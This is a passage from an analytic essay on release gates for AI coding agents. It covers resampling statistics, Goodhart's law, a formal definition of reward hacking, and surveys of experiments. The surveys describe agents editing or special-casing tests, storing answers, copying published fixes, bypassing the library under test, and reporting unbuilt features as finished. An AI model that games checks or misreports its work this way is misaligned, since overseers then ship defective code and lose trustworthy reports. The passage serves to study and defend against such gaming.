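With the figures used so far, a is 0.63 and s is 0.69. One draft succeeds 63 percent of the time and five raise that to 91.0 percent, but no number of drafts can raise it above a/s, which is 91.3 percent. The other 8.7 percent is false passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues more generally that drawing new solutions until one passes cannot lower the chance that a passing solution is wrong.

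In practice, drafts that pass on later attempts are more likely to be defective than those that pass early, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 10 percent of drafts defective, and half are hard, with 50 percent defective. The average defect rate is still 30 percent, and a draft that passes on the first attempt still has an 8.7 percent chance of a defect. But the tasks that reach a fourth attempt are nearly all hard, and a draft that passes then has a 17 percent chance of a defect.

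Stroebl and colleagues therefore account for the harm of each false pass, and find that the best number of attempts is finite and often small, even when attempts are free. In the example, releasing a fourth-attempt draft makes sense only if a false pass does less than about 4.9 times as much harm as a sound release does good. A payment system probably doesn't meet that condition, and in that case its round cap should be lower than three or five, whatever the tokens cost.

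### What a sample without defects shows

A team can't calculate its miss rate from the gate's records, because the records don't list the defects that everyone missed. The team has to re-examine some of the released work. If people thoroughly inspect n randomly chosen released changes and find no serious defect, then by the rule of three, the true rate of serious defects among released changes is below about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence.

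If the true defect rate is p, the chance of drawing n sound changes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small. A higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. So 100 sound changes support a claim that the rate is under 3 percent, 300 support under 1 percent, and 3,000 support under 0.1 percent. A small sample is weak evidence. At a defect rate of 8.7 percent, ten changes picked at random would all be sound about 40 percent of the time.

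*Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions also apply to a passed gate. If the people who re-examine the code catch only 70 percent of serious defects, a clean sample of 100 supports an upper limit of 3/70, or about 4.3 percent, on the rate of such defects. If they only waited for complaints, the sample may not support any limit, since a leak that nobody has noticed produces no complaint.

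The bound also applies only to the process that produced the sample. Teams have to restart the count whenever they change the author model or rewrite the reviewer prompt, which is awkward for those that do both every few weeks.

### Coverage and detection

Review coverage is one of the few quantities in these calculations that a gate can compute exactly. It is only half of what matters. If defects are equally likely anywhere in a change, then

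chance of finding a defect = coverage × detection in what was read

A reviewer who reads every file and notices half of the defects finds fewer than one who reads 80 percent of the files and notices 70 percent of the defects there, or 56 percent of the total. With the earlier base rate and false-alarm rate, a clean report would leave a 19.2 percent chance of a defect from the first reviewer and 17.3 percent from the second. Yet only the first report would meet a requirement for 100 percent coverage.

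This trade-off is likely wherever a reviewer has a fixed budget of time or tokens, since reading more files means reading each one less closely. A coverage clause is still worth having, but the rule also needs evidence about how well reviewers detect defects. One way to get it is to plant known defects in a few changes and count how many the reviewers report.

Defects are rarely spread evenly, either. In the 12-file invoice change, one file controls which customer may open which invoice. If that file carries 30 percent of the risk and the reviewer skips it, coverage by count is 11 out of 12, or 92 percent, but those 11 files carry only 70 percent of the risk. If the reviewer detects 70 percent of the serious defects in the files they read, the review would find 49 percent of all serious defects. Weighting files by risk would correct the coverage figure, but someone would have to judge the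 weights.

Test coverage measures how much of the code runs during the tests, but a test can run a function without checking what the function returns.

### Goodhart's law

The discussion so far assumes a constant miss rate. A measured rate may be accurate at first and quite wrong two months later, after the loop has spent that time producing work that passes. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the general version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

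The word "ceases" in Goodhart's law is often too strong, and the law covers several different processes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

**Regressional.** Anyone who selects work by an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. If an author agent writes ten drafts and the gate releases the one with the fewest findings, that draft is probably better than most, but its review was probably also lenient. If code quality and reviewer noise each account for half of the variation in the counts, and both are normally distributed, a draft with ten fewer findings than average is only about five findings better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest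 variant to beat, because one can discount the score.

Whether it stays harmless depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. When huge errors are more common than huge differences in the goal, the work with the highest scores can be worse than work that scores just below it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong regime and the opposite case, where huge differences in the goal are more common than huge errors, the benign regime.

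A broken review is one kind of huge error. If one review in 200 crashes and reports nothing, while only one large change in 1,000 deserves an empty report, then about five out of six empty reports come from crashes. A gate that picks the shortest report from many drafts would mostly pick crashed reviews, and would do so more often as the number of drafts grew. Failing closed removes these errors, which helps more here than a slightly more accurate reviewer would.

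**Extremal.** Selection can push the work into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Suppose a team measures its reviewer on changes of a few hundred lines and finds that short reports correlate with sound code. The loop then rewards finishing in the fewest rounds, and the author agent starts bundling its work into changes of several thousand lines. If the reviewing software truncates long files, as OpenAI's tutorial-repair loop does, a short report may mean that most of the code never reached the reviewer.

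This can happen without anyone intending it. *Embedded Agency* notes that the extremal form of Goodhart's law is harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. A sample taken before the system grew would not show the shift.

The **causal** variant arises when the people in charge intervene and their intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. The regressional and extremal variants need only selection. Suppose changes with many tests have historically had few defects because careful developers wrote both the tests and the code. If the team then instructs its agents to add more tests, the number of tests rises without any increase in care, so a high number stops predicting few defects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with the length of answers. If informative answers tend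 to be long, selecting for length brings longer answers that are no better.

Teams can also alter a link between the goal and the record. Normally, a defect makes a test fail, and the failure reaches the gate. If the team sets the build to rerun failed tests and record only the last result, fewer failures reach the gate, but the intermittent defects remain. Most directly, someone can change the measure itself, like the teacher in Manheim and Garrabrant's example who alters the grades. The equivalent here is a manager who downgrades a finding the evening before a launch.

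In the **adversarial** case, another party with its own goals acts on the measure. It may exploit a choice that the gate's designers have already made, for instance by placing a harmful change where it knows the reviewers don't look. Or the designers may create the problem themselves by rewarding the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant name this second case after a story from colonial India, which they treat as possibly legendary, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a team scores its reviewer agent by the number of findings that the author agent resolves, the reviewer does best by reporting trivial problems that are easy to fix.

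An author agent instructed to pass the gate is in a similar position, since it may change something the designers assumed was fixed, such as the list of files in scope. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that this would probably change. Experiments with coding agents now show that it has. The category is still the least clear of the four, as Manheim acknowledged in a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, where he said it needed more work.

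### A definition of reward hacking

Goodhart's law describes a tendency. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer an exact definition of when it can do harm. They compare two scoring rules, a true one and a proxy. A policy is an agent's complete way of behaving, including any randomness, and J(π) is the score that the policy π earns on average. The pair of rules is hackable if the agent has two available policies, π and π′, such that

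J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The agent could move to a policy that the proxy ranks higher than its current one but that is actually worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is crude but unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

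They also vary the value of the rooms, and the arithmetic fits a limit on medium findings fairly well. Suppose three medium findings are open, with true harms of 1, 1.5 and 3, and the gate counts each as one. Closing the two smaller ones lowers the count by 2 and the harm by 2.5, while closing the largest lowers the count by 1 and the harm by 3, so the count ranks the worse repair higher. If the largest harm were 2, this would never happen, so whether equal counting is safe depends on how wide a range of harms the reviewers put under one label.

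Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, two scoring rules are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Average reward is linear in how often the agent does each thing, so if two non-constant rules rank policies differently, they will put some pair of mixed policies in opposite orders. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true rule does, though it isn't always a simplified version of the true rule. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the way to prevent hacking is to limit what the agent can do or how hard it optimises. For a gate, this is an argument for permissions and round caps, and against relying on a longer list of conditions to close every gap.

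The definition is strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if no real agent would ever find the bad policy, and its authors acknowledge that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a proxy that tracks the true score under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it gets a lower true score than the reference policy. A team can come close to testing this by checking whether the author agent's work gets worse once passing becomes the aim. The reference is the way the agent works when nothing depends on passing.

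### Selection without intent, and gaming

A repair loop can make a passed gate weaker evidence of quality, even when every agent acts honestly. The author agent fixes the defects that reviewers report, but the ones they can't see stay in the work. If reviewers can see three quarters of the defects, nearly all that remain after a few rounds are from the other quarter. Another review by the same reviewer then reports fewer defects but adds little information. Possible remedies are to give the last clean report less weight, add a reviewer with different blind spots, and check a sample of the released work.

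Gaming is different because the agent takes a step that changes the record but leaves the fault in place. Discounting doesn't help much, since the agent can repeat the step. The remedy is to prevent the agent from taking that step, or to check the work in a way the agent can't affect.

The border between them is blurred. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on the verdicts of imperfect checkers may learn to exploit the checkers' weaknesses. Such a model may produce code that satisfies the tests and little else, without any step in the run that looks like a decision to cheat. For someone deciding whether to trust a pass, it matters less what the agent intended than which quantities in the record can improve while the work stays as it was. The main ones are these:

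| What the gate reads | Honest reason for it to change | What can stay as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Severity labels | The reviewer overrated the harm | The defect, under a milder label |
| Scope of review | The files are machine-generated | Faults in code that no one reads |
| Tests | The requirement changed, or a test was wrong | Behaviour that the old test would have caught |
| Open findings | The repair worked, or the finding was mistaken | The fault, now off the list |
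| Old or new problem | The bug predates the change | The bug, now outside the count |
| Reviewer's settings | Close reviews cost too much | Defects that a closer review would report |

The quantity in each row can change for a legitimate reason, so a rule can't simply freeze them all. A sensible rule is based on who may change each quantity and whether that party gains from the change.

Skalse and colleagues mention a distinction between reward tampering, in which the agent corrupts the process that produces the score, and reward gaming, in which it gets an undeserved score without interfering with that process. Deleting a test would be tampering, and writing code that handles only the tested cases would be gaming. They call the distinction somewhat imprecise, but it is still useful to whoever maintains the gate, because file permissions stop an agent from deleting tests but not from writing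 code that handles only the tested cases.

### When a target stays useful

Targets can still be useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce performance. A target is most reliable when faking a pass takes more effort than doing the work. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as the clearest case, because a formal proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so an agent has to find one to pass. The agent could still prove a weaker statement than the team needed, so someone has to read the statement, but that is much less work than reading the proof.

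Most software has no such checker, so it helps to hide part of the target. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, observes that people can't game a measure they don't know, though they may still aim at the goal behind it. Held-out tests work on this principle. He adds that secrecy wears off when a measure gives repeated feedback. Five pass-or-fail results carry at most five bits of information about the hidden tests, while five lists of failed tests with error messages carry far more. But an author agent needs those messages to repair its work, so a team can keep one set of tests for repair and another for release, and replace the release set once its contents have leaked. Manheim compares this to schools writing new exams each year.

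It also helps to vary the review. A team might draw the reviewer at random from several models, or send a random tenth of released changes to a person. If an agent used the same trick in 22 changes, there would then be a 90 percent chance that a person inspected at least one of them, though that person would still have to recognise the trick. Manheim's main worry about secrecy and randomness is that people find them unfair. That objection seems weak when a coding agent is being measured, but stronger if the company also judges an engineer by how often that agent passes.

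Adding measures helps only if they fail in different ways. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on all the tests. Likewise, ten conditions that all rely on a log written by the author agent are about as trustworthy as one.

A gate has an advantage over most targets because it sets a threshold. Once the work passes, the agent gains nothing by reducing the number of findings further, so there is less pressure on the measure than in a contest for the shortest report. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result called Goldilocks' Law: even a proxy that carries little information about the true goal can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. However, Manheim relays a remark by Steven Shorrock that people tend to use a limit as a target, with the maximum duty hours of flight crews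 as the example. A gate that tolerates five medium findings may likewise start to receive many changes with exactly five.

To find out whether a target is still working, a team has to keep comparing it with a better measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks the correlation between a proxy and the true reward over a moving window. A value near 1 means that the proxy tracks the true reward closely, and a drift towards 0 means that it has stopped doing so. For a gate, the true value would have to come from people who re-examine a sample of the work. The sample would have to include blocked changes, because released changes all have the same verdict and a constant can't correlate with anything. People would also need to take the sample while the loop is running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a proxy needs validation under the pressures it will guide, and a miss rate measured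 on code that nobody had tuned to the reviewer doesn't meet that standard.

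## Experiments with tests as the gate

The simplest mechanical gate releases a program when its tests pass. To find out how reliable a pass is, researchers need a second check that the agent that wrote the program can't influence, such as held-out tests or an inspection of the finished code. Several groups have run experiments with such a check since late 2025. They disagree about how often a pass is misleading, partly because they define "misleading" differently.

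### Passing the parts and failing the whole

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs from scratch. The reference versions range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The specification requires these combinations, and each task's reference program passes both sets of tests.

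The quantity of interest is the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. A search program had the agent revise its work repeatedly and chose which version to keep. There were about 2,000 runs, though the paper's per-agent counts don't add up to its total.

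Every model could get close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but the held-out scores were much lower and varied widely. Claude Code's held-out score was 43 to 48 percentage points below its visible score, depending on the search method.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. The line rose by 27 points (28 in the abstract) for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, or about 50 points from the JSON parser to the kernel. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, so at least one large program passed every visible test and no held-out test. But the fit has an R² of only 0.21, so length explains about a fifth of the variation. A long program made of separate modules can be easier than a shorter one whose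 parts all interact.

The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst runs often got worse in the later steps. In one run on the C compiler task, for example, Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. It also produced a version with no compiler, only a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search program kept this version because its visible score was higher, and a gate based only on the visible tests would do the same.

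### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests, which seems too strong. When the visible score is close to 100 percent, the gap is roughly the share of held-out tests the program fails, and those tests are harder than the visible ones. Suppose each feature of an honestly written program works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. Tests of one feature then pass 95 percent of the time and tests that combine five features pass 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, of the time, so the gap is 18 points without any gaming.

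One of their own cases also counts against the strong reading. They ran SpecBench's tests on a 186,000-line C compiler that Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and with a different test suite. Nobody had tuned the compiler to SpecBench's visible tests, but it still passed more of them (97.8 percent) than of the held-out tests (83.3 percent). Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected. The test suite used during its development had only checked valid programs.

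Weaker models, as ranked by a general-knowledge exam, had larger gaps. Lack of skill explains this more easily than a greater willingness to game the tests. Zhao and colleagues classified the finished programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the features worked separately but didn't share the information they needed to work together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, and Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

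A gap of zero isn't reassuring either. On the compiler task, some programs had no gap because they didn't work at all. A team is therefore better off looking at the held-out score itself, though it can't tell from that score why a program failed. The remedy depends on the cause, since file permissions won't help an agent that can't design a database.

### Why a random sample of tests adds little

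SpecBench suggests that held-out tests are very useful, but *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that they added little to a model judge. The study used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and let the agents read and edit the visible tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, clear gaming was rare, occurring in 0.7 percent of attempts by Codex with GPT-5, 2.1 percent by Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and 0.7 percent by Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Code also submitted shortcuts in 20.7 percent of its attempts, which handled many inputs but did not solve the general problem. The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. On these, the three agents hard-coded answers in 44, 33 and 22 percent of attempts respectively.

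The best judges made very few errors on the sound problems. GPT-5, reading only the problem and the final code, missed no known case and raised one false alarm. The held-out tests made more errors. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed them, and four of the 14 submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one were honest mistakes.

The two studies have conflicting results mainly because they used different kinds of held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues set aside a random 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten. A random sample will catch stored answers, but a shortcut that passes the visible tests will probably pass the held-out ones too, because both sets have the same gaps. Zhao and colleagues deliberately wrote held-out tests that differ from the visible ones.

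The studies also addressed different questions. Gabor and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent had cheated. They would have classed a database with badly connected features as legitimate but incorrect, so a judge looking for cheating should let it through. Their result therefore doesn't show that a judge can replace held-out tests in a release rule.

The evidence for the judge is also thin. The comparison included only 12 true cases, and people mainly reviewed submissions that a judge or another check had flagged, so any cheating that every check missed would have counted as honest work. Contest programs are also short. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found that Claude judges detected 86 to 89 percent of gaming on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent when the agent was repairing a real project with many files. In one case that a judge missed, the author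 agent justified the wrong behaviour as backward compatibility.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong and colleagues could count the judges' misses because no honest solution could pass the tests in their tasks. They started with 103 contest problems and 349 real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to open-source projects, and altered the tests to contradict the specification. For example, a test might require a function that recognises primes to report that 7 is not prime. Some versions had a single wrong answer, and others required two incompatible results. They told the agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

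GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests required a wrong answer, but only 2.9 percent of the contest problems with such tests. On SWE-bench tasks whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 passed about half. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the tested case, gave a different answer when called again, or changed what counted as equal. Claude models mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods.

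These rates don't apply to ordinary work. Gabor and colleagues point out that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, although here the instructions forbade it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) instead examines whether agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. In EvilGenie, gaming was also many times more common on the nine problems with faulty tests than on the rest. Checking the tests for contradictions before the loop starts may therefore prevent a good deal of gaming.

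Results for newer models vary widely. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reran 348 of the SWE-bench tasks with recent Claude models, with and without notes from earlier sessions. Among finished runs without notes, the gaming rate was 22 percent for Fable 5, 30 percent for Sonnet 5, 60 percent for Opus 4.8 and 88 percent for Opus 4.7. With notes, these rates rose to 34, 49, 95 and 95 percent, while Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 60 percent. A team that measures the rate on a fresh agent may therefore underestimate it for an agent that remembers its previous work.

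Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models 20 small Python tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never gamed the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86 percent of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. In their reasoning, these three models recognised the contradiction in 95 percent of runs, but their reports clearly disclosed it in only 27 percent. A gate that relies on the author agent's report would usually miss the problem.

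### A perfect score for the wrong product

Even sound tests can give a misleading pass. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) of Microsoft asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for another web framework. The existing table was the specification, and 222 tests compared the new table's behaviour with the old one's. The tests ran on a demo page, because a library displays nothing until a page uses it. The agent did nine runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six of the 18 runs, it had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them and see the names of failing tests, but it couldn't read the test code.

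Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With them, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, and in the twelfth the agent never ran the suite. But in seven of those 11 runs, the agent wrote at least some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo page, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, though its report listed sorting, selection and resizing among the finished parts.

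Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing a library function with one that does nothing and running the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so the library wasn't doing the resizing. In a Claude run where the page did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed. A gate could apply this check mechanically once someone has identified the code that is supposed to provide the tested feature.

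This probably counts as reward hacking under the definition from Skalse and colleagues, since a demo page without a library scores higher than a real library that passes 189 tests. The paper doesn't call it that, because the tests are correct and a complete library would pass them all.

The tests also helped in four Claude runs, where the page used the library throughout and passed all 222 tests. No agent did this without the suite. Even these four libraries lacked the file needed to publish them and had no tests of their own, whereas Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without the suite. The study covered only 18 runs on one task, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

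### Finding the published answer

SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that somebody has already fixed, so an agent may be able to find the fix on the web or in the project's later history. Cursor, which sells a code editor and trains its own coding models, measured how much this raises scores. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compares a standard harness (the software that runs the agent) with a strict one that removes the project's history and blocks most internet access.

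On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent in the strict harness, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points, Composer 2.5 lost 7.5 and Opus 4.6 lost 0.3, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8, depending on effort.

Cursor also used a model to audit 731 runs by Opus 4.8, and the audit classified 63 percent of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. Those runs would account for about 55 of the 87 points. But the strict harness lowered the score by only 14 points, so if nothing else changed, Opus could have worked out most of the answers it looked up.

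Cursor, a vendor that competes with Anthropic, produced these figures itself, though its own model had the largest drop. The strict harness also blocks ordinary documentation, which may explain some of the drop. Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that attempts increased when Cursor told the model to work without stopping.

Some of the newest models do much better on this kind of task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classes 36 of 49 passes by Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro as unearned, but none of 96 by GPT-6 Astra. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents and found that the share of software tasks on which an agent sought the existing fix ranged from zero, for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, to 68 percent. But averaged over ten kinds of work, including mathematics and board games, the cheating scores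 were 11 percent for Opus 5.5, 47 for Astra and 72 for Sol, so a clean record on one kind of task is weak evidence about others. Cheating is also common in security exercises, where *Every Model Cheats* (2026) counted it in 78 of 210 passes.

These results matter less than the others for a release gate, because a copied fix is usually correct and a company's new invoice page has no published answer to copy. The results matter more to a team that chooses its author agent by benchmark score.

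### Remedies that researchers have tested

| Remedy | Experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Zhong and colleagues | Gaming fell almost to zero, and honest passes on the original tasks also fell |
| Make the tests read-only | Zhong and colleagues | Edits to tests no longer counted, but other tricks remained |
| Stricter instructions, contest problems | Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% |
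| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| Let the agent stop and call a person | Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Opus 4.1 |
| State that the specification takes priority | Ozer and Nti | No gaming in 280 runs |
| Announce that a person will review every file change | Ozer and Nti | No reliable effect |
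| Warn that the tests are an aid and not the goal | Ma and colleagues | Opus 4.7 always used the library, but GPT-5.5 bypassed it in both runs that used the tests |
| Add combined tests to the visible set | Zhao and colleagues | The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for one database and rose by 25 for the C compiler |

Hiding the tests also hides useful feedback, which may explain the loss of honest passes. If a hidden test is wrong, a correct program will fail and the agent can't see why. Read-only tests avoid both problems and need only a file permission. They worked especially well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests.

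Clear instructions reduced gaming most on small tasks. Ozer and Nti's original prompt told the agent to follow the specification, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Under that prompt, five of their seven models gamed the tests in 65 to 100 percent of runs. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence about which instruction took priority, they found no gaming in 280 runs, so some of the original gaming was probably due to confusion about priority. By the rule of three, that result supports a gaming rate below about 1 percent, but only for small tasks with an obvious contradiction. Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to stop if the tests were flawed, and it still gamed more than half of the SWE-bench tasks with incompatible demands.

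Simple reminders to be honest are less dependable. In their prompts, Phan and colleagues either added "Don't cheat!" or asked the agent to do its own work. Both could reduce cheating substantially, but neither reliably prevented it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to do its own work.

Giving agents permission to stop adds little complexity to a release rule, which already needs a way to pass work to a person. In Zhong and colleagues' version, the agent submits a fixed phrase when it finds an error in the task, which ends the run immediately. Letting agents resubmit after a failure, without this option to stop, raised honest passes on SWE-bench from 80 to 83 percent but also raised gaming on the tasks with incompatible demands from 33 to 38 percent. A higher cap on rounds may similarly increase both honest passes and gaming.

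Blocking access to the answer doesn't stop models from looking for it. In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), nearly every model still searched for a fix that wasn't there. Such attempts can be useful evidence if the gate records them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts in 89 command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one, and a team could do the same in its own repository.

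Asking the agent to review its own work for gaming has given inconsistent results. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up 43 pieces of graphics-processor code and counted a run as hacking if the code was faster in isolation but not in real use. This measure again includes honest failures. The rate was 78.5 percent without self-review. It fell to 61.5 percent when each step had a 15 percent chance of triggering a review, but was 81.6 percent at a 10 percent chance and 79.9 percent at 20 percent. Nothing obvious explains why only the middle setting would work, so the improvement may be noise. A review after every new best score lowered the rate to 59.1 percent on this code but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on ten algorithm problems.

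## Experiments with model reviewers as the gate

A rule such as "no critical or high findings" uses a model's findings as measurements. Researchers test how good those measurements are by giving reviewers code with known defects and counting how many they report. Detection rates range from under 10% to nearly 100%, partly because the experiments use very different kinds of defect.

### How many defects reviewers find

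*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested model reviewers on pull requests that introduced bugs people later reported and fixed in open-source Python projects. Across 174 cases, the best two systems found about a third of the bugs. Both used OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini) that criticised and revised their own reviews. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1 percent, although model judges rated 78 percent of its comments useful. A team that only asks its developers whether the comments are useful could badly overestimate how many bugs its reviewer finds.

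Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, took the same approach to 265 security flaws in nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They confirmed most of the flaws by running an attack on three versions of the code. The attack had to fail before the change that introduced the flaw, succeed after it, and fail again after the repair. Eight recent models found between 32.5 and 78.1 percent of the flaws, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol found the most.

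All of these defects had already got into the projects' code, so they are probably harder to spot than an author agent's average mistake. Planted defects can be easier to spot. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. Fixed checks stopped 18 defects. Of the 47 that reached the model reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 46, and the weakest of eight models caught 31.

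*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used human reviewers' comments as the standard. On 100 pull requests, eight models each raised 21 to 31 percent of the issues that people had raised. A model judge classed 19 to 42 percent of each model's comments as fabricated. These figures are less direct because people don't comment on every bug. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are also old.

| Experiment | Source of the known defects | Share found | False alarms |
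|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Bugs that people later reported and fixed | Up to about 33% | Not measured directly |
| Yang and colleagues | Security flaws, mostly confirmed by an attack | 32.5–78.1% | Not measured directly |
| Kumar | Comments by human reviewers | 21–31% | 19–42% of comments |
| *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* | Planted defects | 66–98% of those that reached the reviewer | 0–58% of sound changes |

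These differences greatly affect how far a gate can rely on a clean review. Suppose, as before, that 30 percent of changes have a serious defect and that the reviewer raises a false alarm on 10 percent of sound ones. If the reviewer finds a third of the defects, a clean review lowers the chance of a defect only from 30 to 24 percent. If it finds 78 percent, the chance falls to 9.5 percent. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to use review agents as assistants to people rather than as merge gates, which seems right for the reviewers they tested.

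The results are somewhat better for a rule that blocks only on serious findings. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini found 46 and 49 percent of the high-severity bugs, compared with 27 and 26 percent of the medium-severity ones. However, Claude Opus 4.5 assigned those severities, and two smaller models showed no clear difference between them.

A reviewer can also notice that something is wrong and misdiagnose it. In 68 percent of the misses that Yang and colleagues recorded, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. If such a finding were labelled high, a gate would block the change. The author agent would then fix the reported problem, the reviewer would confirm the fix, and the gate would release the change with the original flaw still in it.

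Adding reviewers helps less than the individual detection rates suggest. The best four models each found about three quarters of the 265 flaws. If their misses were independent, those four would together have missed about one flaw, but all eight models missed the same 23.

### What else affects the count

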